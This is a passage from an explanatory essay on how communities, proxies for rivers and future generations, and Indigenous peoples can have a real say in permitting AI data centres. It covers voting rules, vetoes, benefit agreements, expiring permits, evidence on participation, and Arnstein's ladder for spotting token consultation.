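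The mention in the EU code could still be useful, because a campaign group can ask each signatory what it considered and how. Models can also be tested with AnimalHarmBench, a set of more than 4,000 questions that Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) built to measure whether a model's answers are likely to encourage harm to animals. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, includes the welfare of nonhuman beings among the many things the model should weigh. Like the EU code, it covers the model's conduct but not the building of data centres.

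### Chatbots that speak as animals

Some people have tried using AI to speak for nature. In October 2024, the University of Cambridge's zoology museum let visitors question 13 of its animal specimens, including a dodo, a red panda and a cockroach. Visitors typed or spoke into their phones, and an AI model replied in the first person with facts about the specimen and its species. The museum wanted to interest people in biodiversity and learn what they asked, and nobody used the answers to make decisions.

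The same technique would be misleading in a planning decision. The model learned from human writing, so its dodo repeats what people have said about dodos. Whoever writes its instructions can make a river sound angry or relaxed about a data centre, and a listener could not tell which was more accurate. The first-person voice also makes a guess sound like testimony. If an AI company consulted its own chatbot about a wetland it wanted to build on, it would in effect be appointing itself the wetland's guardian.

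AI is more useful for recording what animals do. BirdNET, a program from Cornell University and Chemnitz University of Technology, recognises thousands of bird species by their calls. A council could require a developer to leave recorders on a site for a year before construction and for several years afterwards, and to give the recordings to an independent ecologist. BirdNET makes mistakes, but people can check its identifications by listening to the recordings. If warblers stopped singing near the building after its fans started, the council would have evidence for ordering quieter fans, provided the permit gave it that power.

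## Weighing the voices and checking that they counted

A council that has heard from a river's guardian, a commissioner for future generations and the residents next door still has to decide whether to permit the data centre. It could treat what they said as advice and ignore it, or let one of them veto the project. Several rules fall between these two, and the same testimony can lead to opposite decisions depending on which rule the council follows.

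### Advice and written reasons

Advice is the weakest form of influence, because the decision-maker can ignore it. It is also quick, and nobody has to settle first how much each voice should count. Sometimes it works, and *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes an example from Denver. Local shops were overcharging poor residents, and city planners assumed the residents needed lessons in consumer skills. The residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, often when no other place nearby would. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to create credit institutions.

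The Denver planners were willing to learn, but a council that has already promised a site to a developer may not be, and residents who can only advise have no power over it. Advisory processes also favour whoever can submit the most comments. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that a campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million of those.

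Officials who have to give written reasons must state the main objections and explain why they accept or reject each one, so the number of letters matters less. This takes some staff time but leaves the decision with people whom voters can dismiss. Courts can also review the reasons, and US judges can strike down a federal regulation if the agency ignored significant comments. But judges usually ask only whether a reason is lawful and rational, and a good planning lawyer can write such a reason for almost any decision. Well-funded objectors can also delay decisions by submitting hundreds of technical points and suing over any that officials miss. Letting officials answer similar points together would limit that delay.

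### Weighted votes and vetoes

A vote gives a group part of the decision, and weighting votes can protect a group that others outnumber. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for certified timber, divides its members' votes equally among economic, social and environmental chambers. Within each chamber it splits them equally between the global North and South, so southern members keep half the votes even if there are far fewer of them. This system suits a permanent body that makes many decisions, but it is harder to apply to a single permit because everyone can see in advance which side the weights will favour.

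Of these rules, only a veto guarantees that a small group can protect something. It also gives a developer good reason to approach the group early, when a refusal would cost little. But a group with a veto can hold out for money, and outsiders can buy its support. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, a single deputy could break up a session of Poland's parliament, and foreign powers paid deputies to do it. A data-centre company could likewise pay a veto-holder to block a rival. The risk is smaller if the veto covers only serious harm and its holder has to answer to an assembly.

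### Compensation, shared ownership and expiring permits

In a benefit agreement, a developer promises the neighbours money, jobs or something useful such as a new water main, usually in return for their support. The neighbours can enforce the contract in court, which makes it more reliable than a promise at a public meeting. But the best-organised residents tend to negotiate it, and they can sign only for themselves.

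Offers of money can also backfire. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in the Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen whether they would accept a nuclear waste store, and about 51 per cent said yes. When the question included a yearly payment, support fell to about 25 per cent. Apparently some residents had seen acceptance as a civic duty and thought the payment looked like a bribe. People may react differently to a data centre, because it more obviously serves a company's customers than the nation.

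Neighbours can also own part of a project, as the Woodland Cree plan to do. In 2009 Denmark began requiring wind-farm developers to offer at least 20 per cent of the shares to people living nearby. Poor households can seldom afford shares, but a trust can hold shares for them. Arnstein describes a factory in a black district that was started with about $600,000 of federal money and that its workers were to own through such a trust. Local owners would face the same conflict of interest as the Woodland Cree government, so someone else should monitor the site.

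All of these arrangements apply to a decision made before the data centre is running. A permit that expires gives people another hearing once the effects are known. US hydroelectric dams, for example, need a new licence every 30 to 50 years. In 1997 the federal regulator refused one to the Edwards Dam in Maine, and after the dam was removed in 1999, migratory fish could again swim further up the Kennebec River.

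Computing changes faster than dams do. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) advises public bodies to reassess an AI system after it goes live, at intervals that depend on how much harm it could do. A good time to reassess a data centre would be when its owner replaces the chips, perhaps every five years, because the owner is about to spend heavily anyway.

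Lenders will charge more for a building that could lose its permit. By the renewal date, the town may also depend on the data centre's taxes and the original objectors may have moved away, while the company will still have its lawyers. One compromise is to let the company keep its right to occupy the land but have its permitted levels of water use, noise and exhaust expire unless officials renew them.

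### A vote with twelve seats

Suppose a committee of twelve votes on the hypothetical 300-megawatt data centre. The developer has two seats, the government two and AI users three, and all seven members favour the project. The host community has two seats, and an Indigenous people, a proxy for future generations and a proxy for the river have one each. These five members oppose it.

| Rule | For | Against | Result |
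|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per seat | 7 | 5 | Passes |
| The five opposing seats get two votes each | 7 | 10 | Fails |
| Same weights, but a benefit agreement wins over the host community | 11 | 6 | Passes |
| Any of the above, with an Indigenous veto | 7 or 11 | 5, 10 or 6 | Blocked |

If each seat has one vote, the five opponents lose whenever the other seven vote together, however good the opponents' evidence is. Arnstein warned that poor residents with a minority of seats on a board could be "easily outvoted and outfoxed".

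If each of the five seats has *w* votes, the project fails when 5*w* is greater than 7, so any weight above 1.4 defeats it. The outcome is therefore the same whether the weight is two or three.

Doubling the votes also makes each opposing seat more valuable to the developer, which needs to win over only one of them to prevail by 9 to 8. It might do so by promising a new wind farm to the proxy for future generations. If the government appoints that proxy, the developer may not need to promise anything. When the host community changes sides, the extra votes meant to protect it become four votes for the project, and the remaining three seats would then need more than seven votes each to stop it.

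The host community may have good reasons to accept, but its agreement does nothing for the river. One remedy is to require two majorities, one of the whole committee and one of the five seats held by the affected groups. The EU's member governments use a similar test for most laws, which need the support of 55 per cent of the states, representing 65 per cent of the population. Under such a rule, the 9 to 3 majority that the benefit agreement produces in the committee would not be enough, because the affected groups would vote 3 to 2 against. The developer would have to satisfy at least one more of these groups, though none would have a veto.

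Who gets a seat matters as much as how the votes are weighted. If AI users had one seat instead of three, the equal vote would be tied at 5 to 5. The farmer in Mozambique and the miners who supply the metals have no seats.

### Who may set the weights

Anyone who sets the weights with a particular project in mind is in effect deciding on that project. The developer would choose equal votes, and the river's proxy would choose doubled ones. The US National Research Council made a similar point when it called "the power to define the questions to be addressed" critical, in a passage that the Federation of American Scientists (2008) quotes.

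A company should not decide how much weight outsiders' views get. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) argue in *Power to the People?* that exercises run by private bodies cannot replace democratic politics, in which decision-makers answer to citizens who have rights. Most of them worked for Google or its AI laboratory, DeepMind, so their argument was not in their employers' obvious interest.

An elected legislature has a better claim to set the weights, although foreigners, future people and nonhuman nature cannot vote for it. It could set them for all large data centres before anyone proposes a site. Members would then not know whether the next data centre will be in their own district, which gives them some reason to be fair to its neighbours. They could still guess that it is more likely to go to a poor rural area than a rich suburb, so the law should let the proxies challenge the weights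 in court.

Leaving the weights to negotiation favours groups that are already organised. In the late 1960s, Philadelphia hastily called a meeting to ask community leaders to endorse its application, more than 400 pages long, for money from Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. The leaders threatened to protest unless they got time to read it. They then replaced the weak advisory role the application offered them with five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, and the city accepted their text word for word. No plan could go to the city council until they had reviewed it and negotiated any differences.

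Arnstein reports that only about fifteen of the first 75 cities in the programme shared significant power with residents, and that in all but one of those fifteen, angry residents had forced the change. Unorganised neighbourhoods would have got nothing this way, and most people affected by a data centre are also unorganised.

### When excluded groups want different things

The holders of the five opposing seats agree only that the first proposal is bad. The river's proxy may want air cooling, which would save about 0.8 billion litres of water a year at the site. But if air cooling raised the data centre's electricity use by 5 per cent, power plants would use 0.47 billion litres more water a year at average US rates, perhaps from another river. The extra electricity would also add 10,500 to 42,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, depending on the grid, and the proxy for future generations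 might object.

The first step is to look for a design that satisfies both proxies. Air cooling with new wind power would do so at a higher price, and the developer should have to show why it cannot pay. Otherwise it can present every conflict as one between the river and future generations, even when it could avoid the conflict by spending more.

Some losses should be ruled out before any bargaining begins. A village should not lose its drinking water for a small cut in emissions, even if most of the other excluded groups would accept the bargain. Beyond such minimums, each group could have the most influence over what it knows and stands to lose. The Indigenous people would have the strongest say over its land, and the river's proxy over the water. This division is imperfect, since moving a building away from a burial ground may put the building closer to the river.

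Groups may also disagree about whether they want data centres at all. Mark Trahant, a journalist who writes about Native American affairs, considers it "absolutely fine" for tribes to pause or refuse data centres, but also wants tribes to discuss what they need from data storage and AI. *Demanding Better Conversations About Data Centers* (Trahant, 2026) treats those needs as a separate question from where the buildings should go. A people could refuse a site on its own land and still want cheap access to computing elsewhere.

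Some conflicts will remain, and somebody will have to lose. The committee should record who lost, what they lost and why. If it announces a consensus instead, the losers will have no record to cite when the permit comes up for review.

### Whether participation improves environmental decisions

Researchers have compared hundreds of environmental decisions to find out whether public participation improves them. In the National Research Council's 2008 review of this work, the chapter *The Effects of Public Participation* concluded that, on average, participation was associated with better decisions that people were more willing to accept, but that it could also make matters worse. The review allowed for the possibility that researchers who like participation are more likely to study it.

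In Beierle and Cayford's study of 239 cases, success varied widely with the form of participation. Fewer than a quarter of the processes built around public meetings and hearings were highly successful, compared with more than 90 per cent of negotiations and mediations. But some of the negotiations reached agreement by leaving people out or avoiding difficult issues. A deal between a developer and a friendly residents' group could look successful for the same reason.

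The review describes a comparison of eight regulations that the US Environmental Protection Agency negotiated with interested groups and six that it wrote in the usual way. Participants preferred the negotiated ones on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the science, but people went to court over both kinds equally often. A developer who negotiates only to avoid lawsuits may therefore be disappointed. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, the council still found that involving the public tended to be worth the delays.

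More recent work suggests that long-term problems need a different kind of process. Rose, Newig and Jager (2025), in *Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?*, analysed 303 public decisions in 23 democracies. They rated each decision's likely environmental effect from −4 to +4 and measured how much participants deliberated by exchanging reasons and learning from one another.

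For long-term problems, decisions scored about half a point higher for each standard deviation (a typical difference between cases) of extra deliberation. The presence of people representing environmental interests made no clear difference. For short-term problems, their presence mattered more and deliberation had a much smaller effect.

If this holds for data centres, the proxy for future generations will achieve little in a meeting where everyone reads out a statement and votes. The proxy needs time to question engineers who have permission to change the design. The evidence is limited, because Rose and colleagues rated the decisions as written, not what happened afterwards, and the cases came from rich democracies. A public agency's own environmental aims also strongly predicted a good result, so participation cannot replace officials who care about the outcome.

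There is some evidence about the effects of control as well as discussion. *Is it just conservation?* (2025) reviewed 648 studies of the role of Indigenous and local communities in conservation and compared ecological results in 170 of them. Results tended to be better where these communities were equal partners or in charge. This may be because communities that manage a forest care for it more than outsiders do, but it may also be because they keep control mainly of forests that nobody else has wanted to exploit.

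### How to recognise token participation

The same research explains why an organiser might want only the appearance of participation. In one experiment in the council's review, 378 people read about NASA's decision to put a nuclear generator on a spacecraft. Those who also read that the public had taken an active part in planning the mission supported the decision more, though both groups ranked the generator's risks similarly. These readers had not taken part in the planning themselves, so a developer can gain the same support from a well-publicised meeting that changes nothing.

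Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They note that when cities require workshops before granting a permit, experts may hold the workshops and ignore what people say. They also argue that participation is often unpaid work. Residents who find faults in a noise study save the developer a consultant's fee, and could reasonably ask to be paid for their work.

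Birhane and colleagues add that an open invitation usually misses the worst-off, who may lack time, literacy or the right contacts. They trace the misuse of participation to the British Empire, which ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs and so made colonial orders look like local ones. A company that deals only with a cooperative village leader uses a similar method.

Arnstein's ladder is still the best-known way to sort such cases. Its eight rungs are ordered by how much power people have over the result. The third column applies them to a data centre.

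| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | Data-centre example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Residents sit on an advisory board that exists only to endorse the project |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Officials treat opposition as fear of technology and offer objectors a course on AI |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | A town hall after the vote, as at Boyce |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | A comment period with no duty to act on the comments |
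| 5. Placation | Tokenism | The river's single seat among twelve |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | A joint committee whose rules neither side can change alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents hold most of the seats on the body that sets water and noise limits |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | A community owns and runs the site |

Arnstein called the ladder a simplification, since neither the powerful nor the powerless all want the same thing. She also took seriously the objections to citizen control, including higher costs and opportunistic leaders. Data centres raise a further problem, because giving one group control may exclude another. A host community with complete control could approve a gas plant whose emissions harm people in 2100, who cannot take part in the decision. The ladder is therefore a good test of whether a group has power, but a poor guide to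 how much it should have.

### Four questions to ask afterwards

Four questions catch most token participation, and an outsider can usually answer them from public records.

1. Was refusal possible? Birhane and colleagues suggest asking whether participants could question the project's existence and withdraw without harming themselves. In 2018 Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days, and the community then kept the recordings from outside companies. It could refuse because it held the recordings. For a data centre, "do not build it" must be among the options, and somebody at the table must have the power to choose it.
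2. Did people have the figures in time? They need them before the last decision that officials can still reverse, and they need to know the alternatives. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers asked for small playgrounds, and suggests that they might have answered differently had they known that free health insurance was possible. Residents who know only about the proposed cooling system cannot ask for a better one.
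3. Were reasons given? A useful reason names the objection and the evidence against it. "We have carefully considered all comments" would fit any project, so it does not show that anybody read them.
4. Did anything change? Compare the first design with the permit, and the permit with the finished building. Challies, Newig and colleagues note that researchers have paid little attention to whether the results of participation reach the final policy and get carried out.

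The answer to the last question is the hardest to interpret. A sound plan may survive every objection, so one unchanged project is weak evidence that a council ignored the public, but a council that has held twenty hearings and never altered a permit is probably not listening. Developers can also stage a concession, for example by applying for 400 megawatts when they want 300 and then accepting 300. The company's earlier requests to the electric utility may show how much it wanted.

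In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a one-year halt to data-centre construction, the first by a US state. Ironcloud (2026), in *As Data Centers Sidestep Tribal Consultations, Tribal Nations Are Fighting Back*, objects that the halt gives the appearance of accountability without structural change. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation had already gone to court in 2025 over a data centre beside its territory. The halt will do more for the nation if the state uses the year to require earlier consultation, rather than returning to the old procedure when the year ends.

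Google's data centre in Canelones does fairly well on the fourth question, because public comments led to an estimate of its carbon emissions. It does worse on the second, because officials allowed key documents to be delayed until after construction. A single score would hide this difference, so whoever checks a project should publish the four answers separately.

Whoever checks that the voices counted should not work for the developer or for the officials who approved the project, and there need to be consequences if they did not count. Rakova and Dobbe (2023), in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, recommend that audits of algorithms give people meaningful access to redress. They cite a survey of 189 people connected with such audits, in which lack of enforcement was among the biggest obstacles. For a data centre, redress could mean requiring officials to reopen the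 permit if the developer withheld its water figures until after the vote.
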